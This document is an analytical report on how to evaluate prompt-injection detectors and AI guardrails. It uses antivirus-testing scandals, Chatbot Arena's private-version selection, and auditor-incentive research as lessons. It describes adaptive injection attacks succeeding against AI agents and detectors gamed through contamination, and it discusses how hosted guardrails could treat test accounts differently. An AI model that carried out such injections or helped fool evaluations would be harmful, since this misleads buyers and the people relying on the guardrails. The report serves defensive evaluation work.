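A buyer who replayed only the original injections would have seen them succeed against GPT-5.5 in five of 1,024 tasks and concluded that it was the safer model. The revised attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 than against the other model.

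Buying an automated attacker helps, but the attacker may be better at breaking some models than others. Gray Swan trained Shade, the attacker in the Beam test, against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing results across models. A buyer whose assistant runs on another model might get a reassuring result partly because Shade wasn't trained against that model.

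Some results also apply beyond the deployment that was tested. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers broke 284 of the 1,024 tasks on all seven agents, although they developed the attacks separately for each agent. Dziemian and colleagues retested 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from Gray Swan's competition, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A laboratory with skilled attackers can therefore find weaknesses that matter to many buyers, and buyers can reuse its attacks in their own trials.

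Private trials also do little for anyone except the company that runs them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sharing evaluation findings, but a company that publishes a failed trial may show attackers its weaknesses. If 50 customers each run a trial with the vendor's help, the vendor may see all 50 results while each customer sees only its own. A vendor with a better product also gets no public score to show other buyers.

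Companies could reduce the risk by giving their scenarios and totals to an industry group that removes the details of each deployment. Results for detectors would be the most useful, since other companies receive similar messages. Results from permission checks are less useful, because they mostly show how one company set up its own assistant.

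## Whether the product tested is the product sold

Pooled trial results from 50 customers would help other buyers only if the vendor gave everyone the same product. Laboratory tests, adaptive attacks and certificates depend on the same assumption. That assumption proved false in antivirus testing in 2015, when three laboratories found that one vendor's tested product had different default settings from the version its users had, and that another vendor's product treated the test programs differently from other programs.

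### Qihoo 360's two configurations

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company with about 500 million monthly users of its PC software, gave away its antivirus product. The product contained four detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One, QVM, was Qihoo's own, and Qihoo licensed another from the Romanian company Bitdefender. In early 2015, the product was tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 test, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

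On 30 April 2015 the laboratories published a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Every version Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off by default. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions released in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender off by default. Users could change these settings, but most people never do. The laboratories said the public configuration gave considerably less protection and was more likely to raise false alarms. They revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

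Routine testing does not seem to have uncovered the difference. China Daily's *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) cites sources who said the investigation followed an article an anonymous observer published on 20 April. The anonymous article appeared on a platform run by Baidu, one of Qihoo's rivals.

Qihoo 360 replied that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said the licensed engine was off in the public version because most of its users had slow computers. Qihoo then announced that it would withdraw from all three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

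The reply may be partly true. In a forum thread, *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate* (FleischmannTV, 2015), one member quoted a line in which AV-Comparatives reported that the tested product used the Bitdefender engine without QVM. If that line predates the dispute, AV-Comparatives knew which engine it was testing. But the laboratories say they had to ask Qihoo several times before it confirmed that users got a different default. A vendor can declare a setting accurately and still mislead people, because most readers of a ranking assume that the product was tested in its usual configuration.

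Later scores give an idea of how much the choice of engine can matter. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists results for several Qihoo products, each on a scale up to 6:

| Date | Product | Engines | Protection | Performance | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 360 AntiVirus | QVM | 5.5 | 5 | 6 |
| August 2015 | 360 AntiVirus | Bitdefender and QVM | 6 | 4 | 6 |
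| October 2017 | Total Security | Default | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| October 2017 | Total Security | Avira and Bitdefender | 4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

In October 2017 the same product scored 1 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the licensed engines. A buyer who saw only the second score would have greatly overestimated how well the default installation protected them. The usability score, which mainly reflects false alarms, was the same for both, so this test doesn't support the claim that the default engine raises more false alarms.

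The gap was sometimes smaller. A version labelled QVM scored 5.5 for protection in December 2014, half a point below the two-engine version in August 2015. That label is also hard to reconcile with the laboratories' finding that QVM was off in everything Qihoo submitted. The performance scores weakly support Qihoo's explanation about slow computers. The version with both engines scored a point lower in 2015, but the licensed engines made no difference to performance in 2017.

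### Tencent and the speed test

AV-TEST also measures how much an antivirus product slows down a computer by timing ordinary programs while the product is active. Tencent's results improved sharply from one month to the next, which made AV-TEST suspicious. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews for *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's product recognised the test programs by their file names and skipped them. The product's list of names grew each month to match the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's performance dropped significantly.

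The laboratories found this list in all recent public versions of Tencent's product, so AV-TEST could have bought a copy anonymously and got the same flattering result. The list may have made users less safe, because malware with one of those file names could have escaped scanning.

AV-TEST had not published the names of the programs in advance. In *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (The Register, 2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said it was hard to keep anything secret because the software sent so much data back to Tencent. Testing any guardrail that runs on its vendor's servers likewise sends the test material to the vendor.

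The laboratories revoked Tencent's affected awards for 2015 and promised "stricter controls", but didn't say what those would be. In a comment on Cluley (2015), *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, an early developer of antivirus software argued that the laboratories were also at fault, because testers should never trust a vendor and could have prevented the trick by giving the files random names every time. This seems right, although it doesn't excuse Tencent.

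The penalties were fairly short-lived. AV-TEST certified a Qihoo product again that August, this time with both engines named in the listing, and Qihoo was back in Virus Bulletin's reports by April 2016 (Virus Bulletin, *Qihoo 360 Antivirus in VB100*, 2016). Some readers may never have heard about the problem. *VB100 comparative review on Windows 8.1 Pro 64-bit* (Hawes, 2015) mentioned products from Qihoo and Tencent only as submissions that "did not make their way to the final report". A buyer would learn slightly more from SecureIQLab's label for withdrawn products, "Tested, not published".

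### Many private attempts, one public score

A vendor can also submit many versions, see all their scores in private and publish only the best. This happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores AI models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had ten in early 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

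In a test of the effect, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The study also includes a simulation, but its figures conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped and that any provider could test several versions. It estimated that selection raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new votes come in. Willison found the reply disappointing because it did not address vendors hiding their lower scores.

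Much of the disagreement about size comes down to how noisy the scores are. Suppose a vendor enters *N* equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score will be too high by about:

- 0.6σ for two versions
- 1.5σ for ten
- 2.0σ for 27
- 2.2σ for 50

The margins of error in the identical-copies experiment imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies one of about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes.

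The same thing could happen in a guardrail test. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions of a detector that each catch 90% of attacks but miss different ones. In a test with 500 attacks, the standard deviation (σ) of each version's score is about 1.3 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores would average about 92.5%. That is 2.5 points above the true catch rate, twice the gap between first and second place in Li and colleagues' comparison.

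Arena points out that choosing the best version can also be useful if that version really is better and the vendor then sells it. Meta did not release the version it had entered. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the listed Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd when they added it. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The listed model's name included the word "Experimental", so Meta, like Qihoo, could say it had disclosed something.

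Arena has since tightened its rules. When a company puts a model on the site before releasing it, Arena (2026) requires the company to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. Scores collected before release are preliminary until the model receives enough new votes. Companies can still test several versions privately.

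### Why hosted guardrails are harder to check

Antivirus laboratories could take apart their copies of the software, which is how they found flags with the names of test laboratories in products from Qihoo, Baidu and Tencent. They found no evidence that the flags gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage. But many guardrails run only on the vendor's servers, so a tester can send a message and see the verdict but can't inspect the program that produced it.

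The vendor could recognise a tester by the name on the account, the payment card or the network address. It might also be able to recognise one from the traffic alone. In the earlier example, only 0.1% of the email assistant's messages were attacks, whereas 84% of the entries in Li and colleagues' test were harmful. A service could detect that difference within the first few dozen requests.

The vendor could then make the detector more sensitive for that account, or send its messages to a larger and more expensive model, and undo the change after the test. If the test included enough ordinary messages, extra false alarms would reveal the increased sensitivity. A better model might catch more attacks and also raise fewer false alarms, so the false alarms would not reveal the switch.

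There seems to be no public case of a guardrail vendor deliberately treating test accounts differently. But a test account could also get unusual treatment for innocent reasons, and the test result would be just as misleading. An engineer might tune the settings for a promising customer, or an update might reach some accounts before others.

Researchers have studied a similar problem with AI models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a customer who pays for one model and has to work out from the answers whether the provider is running a cheaper one. The provider can make this harder by switching models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response reveals this. With 200 requests, other methods that allowed for the same legitimate settings as API-TAIL could not detect a provider that switched models for 10% of the requests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel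 Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that checks based only on a model's output are often not robust.

A guardrail's verdict contains much less information than a paragraph of text, so identifying the model behind it would be even harder. But buyers only need to know whether a customer's account would get the same verdicts as the laboratory's account, and a tester with both kinds of account can check this directly.

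### Which remedies would work

Anonymous purchase stops a vendor from preparing a special copy for the laboratory, but it might not have exposed Qihoo. Computerworld reported that the laboratories got the software from Qihoo because it was hard to find outside China. According to the joint statement, though, copies in "ostensibly public" sections of Qihoo's websites also had the test configuration, so to find the difference, a laboratory would have had to get the product where most customers got it. The AV-Comparatives representative in the forum thread wrote that nearly all testers already accepted only publicly available products, and that manipulation was still possible.

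A laboratory can easily buy a guardrail anonymously if it is sold online to anyone with a credit card. If it is sold only through a sales team, the laboratory may need a customer's cooperation, and licence terms may forbid the test. The laboratory also has to stay anonymous during the test, so the account should carry ordinary traffic as well as attacks.

Testing with default settings stops testers from choosing flattering options, but the vendor decides what the default is. AV-Comparatives (2015) was already testing products with default settings in March 2015, and the product Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender on by default. With a hosted guardrail, the vendor can set a different default for each account, so a laboratory should ask several customers what settings they started with. If two configurations are common, it can publish results for both, as AV-TEST did in 2017.

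Recorded versions work well for software that customers run themselves. The laboratory can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and customers can compare it with the fingerprint of their own copy. For a hosted service, customers rely on the version number that the vendor's server reports, which may not change when the vendor changes the alarm threshold or the underlying model. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) required services that host another company's model to keep the version unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. A vendor that updates its guardrail every week would struggle to meet that requirement, but it could still log every change and confirm in writing that customers get the same service. This statement can't prevent cheating, but a consumer protection agency could enforce it.

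Repeat tests through ordinary customer accounts are stronger evidence, especially if the vendor doesn't know when they will happen. They also correct for selection, because a version that scored 92.5% partly by luck should score about 90% on new attacks. However, a buyer can't tell from a lower score alone whether the cause was luck, special treatment or an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90%, the tester also needs about 430 attacks on each account. If the tester hides 20 attacks a day among the ordinary account's real mail, the test takes about three weeks.

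The tester can distinguish special treatment from updates by using both accounts during the same period and comparing their verdicts on the same messages. Suppose the tester sends 400 attacks through each account and the verdicts agree on 385. Of the other 15, only the laboratory's account catches 12, and only the customer's account catches 3. If the vendor treated both accounts equally, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

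A laboratory that sees such a split should repeat the comparison with new messages before accusing the vendor, because checking 18 honest vendors this way would have a 47% chance of producing at least one. It should also vary names and wording, as AV-TEST did with its file names, because a vendor that receives the same message from two accounts can link them. Assigning the variants to accounts at random would keep the comparison fair.

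A company that tests a guardrail in its own deployment can test the same account it will later use. But a vendor may look after a trial account more carefully than a paying customer's, so the company should test again after signing the contract. Replaying a small set of saved attacks is enough to detect a large change. If the guardrail caught 45 attacks during the trial and later misses 10% of such attacks, replaying all 45 has about a 99% chance of revealing at least one miss, provided the vendor hasn't learned to recognise those messages.

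## Whether test material stays unknown to vendors

A product may already recognise the attacks the first time a laboratory tests it if the vendor built or tuned it on data that included the test material or near copies of it. This is called contamination. The vendor may receive the samples directly, copy other vendors' verdicts on them, or train on a public collection that the tester also uses. None of these requires dishonesty, because a good vendor collects every attack it can find.

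Suppose a detector catches 99% of familiar attacks and 70% of new ones. If 80% of the attacks in a test are familiar, it scores

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% = 93.2%

A rival that catches 90% of both familiar and new attacks would rank below the detector that scores 93.2%, although it misses only a third as many new attacks. The ranking would reverse if less than about 69% of the attacks in the test were familiar. The 93.2% therefore depends as much on the tester's choice of attacks as on the detector. Separate rates for familiar and new attacks would be more useful, but the tester needs enough new attacks to measure the second rate. With 100 new attacks, the 70% detection rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

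### The list that every vendor knew

For years, antivirus laboratories tested products on the WildList, a monthly list of viruses that had infected real customers. One of the list's reporters wrote on the security company Cyren's website that a virus joined the list once two reporters had submitted it, and that each antivirus vendor typically had one reporter. Vendors' staff therefore supplied much of the test material.

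According to InternetNews' *Antivirus Products Fail Vista Test*, a product earned the VB100 certificate by detecting every virus known to be in circulation without a false positive. AV-Comparatives wrote that at a 2007 workshop most of the vendors' technical staff admitted that WildList tests were easy to pass and good for marketing. Products that failed had often raised a false alarm or missed a very old virus, and some vendors probably never received the samples. A pass therefore partly showed that the vendor belonged to the network that received them.

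Virus Bulletin acknowledged in *A commitment to quality and reliability* (2008) that "nothing on the list should be new to vendors" and that the certificate measured competence and did not rank products. Measuring competence was a reasonable aim when fake antivirus programs were common. But a buyer who saw "100% detection" on a box could easily take it as a promise that the product would detect future viruses.

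The list was also slow to change. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* found a worm from 2002 and a Windows 95 virus from 2000 on the list for April 2008. In 1999, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev had criticised the list's reporting and its use in tests. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList* (2007), a paper from AV-TEST, noted that many of his points were still unaddressed.

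### Copied verdicts

A vendor can also do well on samples it has never examined. ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) describes an experiment in which Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs and made its own product flag ten of them as malicious. Kaspersky then uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' products. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors were flagging files among those ten.

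ESET, a competitor, called the experiment "a little suspect" and pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky later told SecurityWeek that it had wanted to draw attention to products that block a file only because other vendors do. Panda Security thought no vendor, including Kaspersky, was immune to the problem.

Vendors that copy each other's verdicts can distort a test in two ways. If the tester uploads its samples to a shared scanner to check them, one vendor's verdict may reach the others before the test starts. And if the tester counts a file as malicious because most products flag it, a product that copies the others' mistakes is scored as correct. A guardrail vendor could copy a rival by sending prompts to its service and training on the answers. Agreement between the two products would then be weak evidence that either was right.

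### New samples and who makes them

Testers can avoid familiar samples by making new ones. In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new variants of known viruses. Dunn (2006) reported for Techworld that the magazine wanted to see how the products handled "novel threats not identified on signature lists".

The antivirus industry reacted angrily when Consumer Reports used newly created virus variants in a test. In Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), John Hawes said there was no need to create malware because criminals were already writing plenty. In Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, McAfee's Igor Muttik warned that the new viruses could leak and doubted that the testers could know which variants people would meet in real life. In *Respecting the testing* (2006), Hawes added that the magazine had not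 explained how it made the variants or checked that they worked.

Hawes's complaint is the most serious of these, since a product should ignore a virus that doesn't work. The objections are weaker for prompt injections, because a tester can keep a new injection inside a closed test environment and use a baseline run to check whether it works.

A dispute over the security company Cylance shows how vendor-supplied samples can skew a test. Cylance gave prospective customers files for comparing its product, Protect, with competitors' products. According to SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples*, an engineer found in late 2016 that seven of the 48 files weren't malware, and that only Protect had flagged all 48. Protect scored 100% despite seven false positives, while a product that correctly flagged only the 41 malware files would have scored 85%.

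Cylance denied any intent to mislead. Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) says the company downloaded known malware and repacked it automatically so that other products would treat it as new, and that it had fixed the fault months earlier. Even if the test had used 48 working files, Cylance would have known the repacking method and its competitors would not. AMTSO's draft guidelines for agent products address this problem by telling testers to disclose where their attacks come from and to avoid giving any one vendor's contributions too much weight.

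Antivirus laboratories found two ways to get unfamiliar samples without writing viruses:

- A retrospective test freezes each product on a certain date and uses malware that first appeared later.
- A live test finds malicious websites and visits them soon afterwards, with every product running at the same time.

Retrospective and live tests both stop vendors from studying the samples in advance. A retrospective test may underrate a product, because the frozen product can't consult its vendor's online database. A live test is hard to repeat, because malicious sites disappear. It also rewards vendors that quickly copy other vendors' verdicts, although copied verdicts still protect customers.

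A tester can run a retrospective test on a guardrail that customers download, but not on one that runs on its vendor's servers, because the tester can't freeze it. The later attacks also have to be of a kind the guardrail is built to catch. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector got a perfect score on a dataset that overlapped with public data and zero on a newer one, and calls this evidence of memorisation. But the newer dataset contains harmful requests, which an injection detector isn't built to catch.

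### Detectors trained and scored on the same data

Public datasets are probably the main source of contamination for injection detectors. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a detector on 20 of them and found that almost all developers of similar products kept their training data secret. A tester who downloads a public dataset therefore can't tell which products were trained on it.

Developers often test on a held-out part of their own collection, as NeuralTrust did. If they choose that part at random, prompts very similar to the test prompts stay in the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) measured the effect on 5,441 artificial prompts. With a random split, a detector reached 100% accuracy, and 70% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.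 Flagging every prompt as an attack would have scored 66%.

Akhi also ran published detectors on this dataset and on a public one from Deepset. The accuracies on Deepset's data are calculated from Akhi's results for 60 attacks and 56 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Accuracy on Deepset's data | Accuracy on Akhi's data |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 99% | 73% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 70% | 79% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 67% | 94% |

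Deepset's detector ranked first on Deepset's data and last on Akhi's. It had been trained on another part of Deepset's data. A buyer who saw the results for only one dataset would pick the wrong product for the other.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, went further and held out whole datasets. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained classifiers on the internal signals of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The overall measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. For the main model it was 0.996 in an ordinary test and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was missing from training. The drop in accuracy varied widely:

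| Dataset | Other items from it in training | None of it in training |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on the Enron dataset, which consists of harmless company emails. At those rates, an email assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day would raise about 1,740 false alarms instead of about 80.

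The drop may occur because a classifier learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Of the 17 datasets used for this comparison, 11 contained only malicious or only harmless items, so a classifier could label those items by recognising their source. A separate classifier identified an item's source 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the drop.

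A fall in accuracy doesn't prove contamination either. Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. These models look for harmful requests rather than injections. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research, so they may have been harder, and Young says contamination remains unproven. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it correctly passed only 66% of harmless prompts. A model that flags so many prompts will catch some new attacks even if it can't distinguish them from harmless requests.

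Some detectors stay accurate on types of attack left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out four families of attack in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% on average with no false positives. But the detector only had to spot attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool.

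### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A detector can also learn to treat certain words as signs of an attack. Li and Liu's NotInject dataset has 339 harmless prompts, such as a programmer's question about whether to "ignore" a warning, that contain words common in attacks. Four open-source detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly.

Li and Liu's own detector classified 87% of NotInject correctly. They had not trained it on NotInject, but they had generated 1,000 of its training examples with the same language model they used for NotInject and a similar method. A test can therefore be partly familiar to a detector even if none of the test's items appears in the training data.

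For *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) wrote new harmless prompts for six kinds of application, including travel and shopping assistants. The second version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged between 27% and 82% of them, depending on the application. They also report that Li and Liu's detector flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts in five of the six applications and missed at least 98% of the attacks. Such results would be nearly perfect if the detector's answers were reversed, so a labelling error in the study seems more likely than a failure of the detector.

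Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0% to 10.6%, with the highest on prompts containing three suspicious words. But NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train on it or on similar prompts.

In Akhi's study, adding just 24 examples of two previously withheld attack types to a detector's training data raised its accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the share of harmless text in unfamiliar encodings that it classified correctly fell from 92% to 9%, because it had begun to flag encoded text in general. A tester can catch this problem by pairing each attack with a harmless message in the same form.

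### Private benchmarks that vendors own

Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* says that every public injection benchmark has been overfitted by developers "to the point of becoming uninformative". Yet Lakera's documentation lists public datasets that buyers can use to test its product.

PINT, Lakera's alternative, has 3,007 English inputs, including harmless ones that resemble attacks. Lakera keeps the inputs private and promises never to train its product directly on them. Some come from a database of attacks that Lakera collected partly through a public game. Lakera could train on the rest of that database without breaking its promise, and Fomin's results suggest that this could be a large advantage. Competitors can't train on the database unless Lakera gives them access.

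Outsiders also can't check whether Lakera labelled the private items correctly. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), by HiddenLayer, another security vendor, argues that public benchmarks remain essential for transparency, even though they become less useful as developers train on them. A tester therefore has to choose between letting outsiders check the items and keeping them useful for longer.

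### Sealing a test and opening it later

A tester can get some of both benefits by keeping the items secret during the test and publishing them afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint prevents the tester from changing them in between:

1. The tester writes the attacks and harmless messages, labels each one and adds a random string to it. Without the string, a vendor could guess a short message and check the guess against its fingerprint.
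2. The tester publishes a fingerprint of each item before the test.
3. All the products face the items during the same short period.
4. The tester publishes the items and their random strings, and anyone can recompute the fingerprints.

If the fingerprints match, the tester didn't swap items or change labels after seeing the results. A match doesn't show that the items were fair or that nobody leaked them. The tester also has to announce one set in advance. Otherwise, it could seal several and open only the one that suits a sponsor.

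Publishing working attacks can help criminals, and AMTSO's draft leaves open whether testers can safely publish standard test sets. A tester could publish only a random sample and let an independent auditor see the rest. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 items has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. Someone other than the tester should draw the sample.

Testers need to replace published attacks, but replacing a few at a time doesn't help much. If a tester replaces a quarter of the attacks each round, a detector that catches 99% of familiar attacks and 70% of new ones still scores about 92%. Replacing all of them solves that problem but makes it hard to compare one year with the next, because the new set may be harder. The tester can estimate the difference in difficulty by running an unchanged copy of an open-source detector on both sets.

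New wording may not be enough, though. In one of Akhi's tests, the detector that had seen 24 examples caught every attack of the same types, even when the attacks shared no template parts with those examples. Each round therefore needs new types of attack as well as new messages.

Test items are even harder to keep secret from vendors of hosted guardrails, who can log every test message. A tester who repeats each attack 20 times has given the vendor a copy after the first run. Disputes also reveal items, since a vendor can't contest a missed attack without seeing it. The tester can ask vendors to delete the messages but can't verify that they did. It's safer to treat every item as known to the vendor once a hosted product has received it.

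A tester can still measure how much being tested improves a product. Suppose the tester invents 20 types of attack and sends examples of ten randomly chosen types in spring, then new examples of all 20 in autumn. In autumn, the product catches 96% of the examples of types used in spring and 84% of the others, while an unchanged open-source detector does equally well on both groups. The spring test has then probably improved the product's detection of the types it included. Customers benefit from that improvement, but the 84% is the better estimate of how the product handles types of attack it hasn't encountered.

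## Who pays for tests and who may publish them

Inventing new types of attack for every round of testing costs money, and laboratories get much of that money from the vendors whose products they test. This affects which tests take place and which results buyers see, though it doesn't make the results false.

### How laboratories earn money

A laboratory can sell its reports to readers. NSS Labs began this way, selling comparisons of competing products to customers who included users, potential users and vendors. This account comes from the background section of *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, a 2019 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that NSS Labs had brought. Selling subscriptions gives a laboratory a reason to find out things its readers don't know, such as which famous products do badly, but people who don't subscribe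 can't see the results.

A vendor can also commission a test of its own product. NSS Labs did such tests under non-disclosure agreements, and CrowdStrike paid it $150,000 for two of them, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*. A vendor that wants to find weaknesses before attackers do has good reason to ask for a hard test. If it wants a score to advertise, it will prefer a laboratory that tends to give high scores, and it can keep a disappointing result secret.

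Some laboratories charge vendors a fee to take part in a comparison. If every vendor pays the same fee, the laboratory has no direct financial reason to favour any of them. But it needs most of them to come back the following year, which gives it a reason not to upset too many of them.

Finally, a laboratory can pay for a test itself and then sell vendors the right to advertise their results, as SecureIQLab plans to do with its AI comparison. Suppose it costs $360,000 to test 18 products, and the right to advertise a result costs $40,000. The laboratory breaks even if nine vendors buy. If only three have scores worth advertising, it loses $240,000. It therefore earns more when many products do well, or when the test has so many categories that most vendors come first in something.

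Buyers can look at the spread of scores for signs that a laboratory inflates every product's score. Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* (2026) advertises the company's score of 99.07% in a SecureIQLab test of cloud firewalls. The average was 64.55%, and the next-best product was almost 20 points behind. A laboratory that inflated every score would not have produced such a wide spread.

### What happened when somebody else paid the auditors

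There seems to be no experiment on how payment affects security laboratories. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported the readings to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, so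 some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
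- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The terms on which a laboratory works may therefore be a better guide for buyers than its reputation.

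Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Buyers could look for a similar pattern in certified guardrails. If a certificate requires 95% detection and suspiciously many products score between 95% and 96%, somebody should recheck those scores.

The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut it most. Accurate guardrail tests might lead vendors to improve too, but only if a poor result has consequences for them. Gujarat's regulator can have a plant's electricity disconnected, but a guardrail vendor with a poor score mainly risks losing sales.

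The trial doesn't show the effect of payment alone, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Rechecks alone, for example, give auditors little reason to be strict if plants still prefer to hire lenient ones. Rechecking a guardrail is harder than rechecking a chimney, because the vendor may have updated the product since the first test. The law also required these plants to have an audit, whereas a security vendor that dislikes a laboratory can refuse to take part, though the laboratory may test its product anyway.

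### The NSS Labs disputes

In 2017, CrowdStrike declined to join NSS Labs' public comparison of endpoint products, which protect computers and phones. CrowdStrike had lost confidence in NSS Labs after two private tests. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said NSS Labs had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs got access to CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, through a reseller and tested it anyway, until CrowdStrike found out and cut off its access.

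NSS Labs compared 13 vendors and gave two of them, including CrowdStrike, its worst rating, "Caution". CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from releasing the report at a conference that February. The court refused because CrowdStrike hadn't shown that publication would cause it irreparable harm. Kurtz said that the tests were incomplete and that NSS Labs had left some features switched off. Vikram Phatak, then head of NSS Labs, disagreed but said the lawsuit kept him from debating the facts in public. Buyers who read the rating had no way to tell who was right about the settings.

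In September 2018, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. The company alleged that several vendors had agreed to boycott any lab that did not follow a common standard, and that AMTSO then adopted one in May 2018. According to the complaint, a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that month that Symantec would not deal with labs that ignored the standard. The US Justice Department opened a civil investigation in February 2019, according to MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* (2019).

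CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled their lawsuits in May 2019. NSS Labs apologised and retracted the Falcon rating, which had been public for more than two years. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes its statement that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", which matches what Kurtz had said two years earlier. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether NSS Labs changed its mind about the evidence or mainly wanted to end an expensive dispute.

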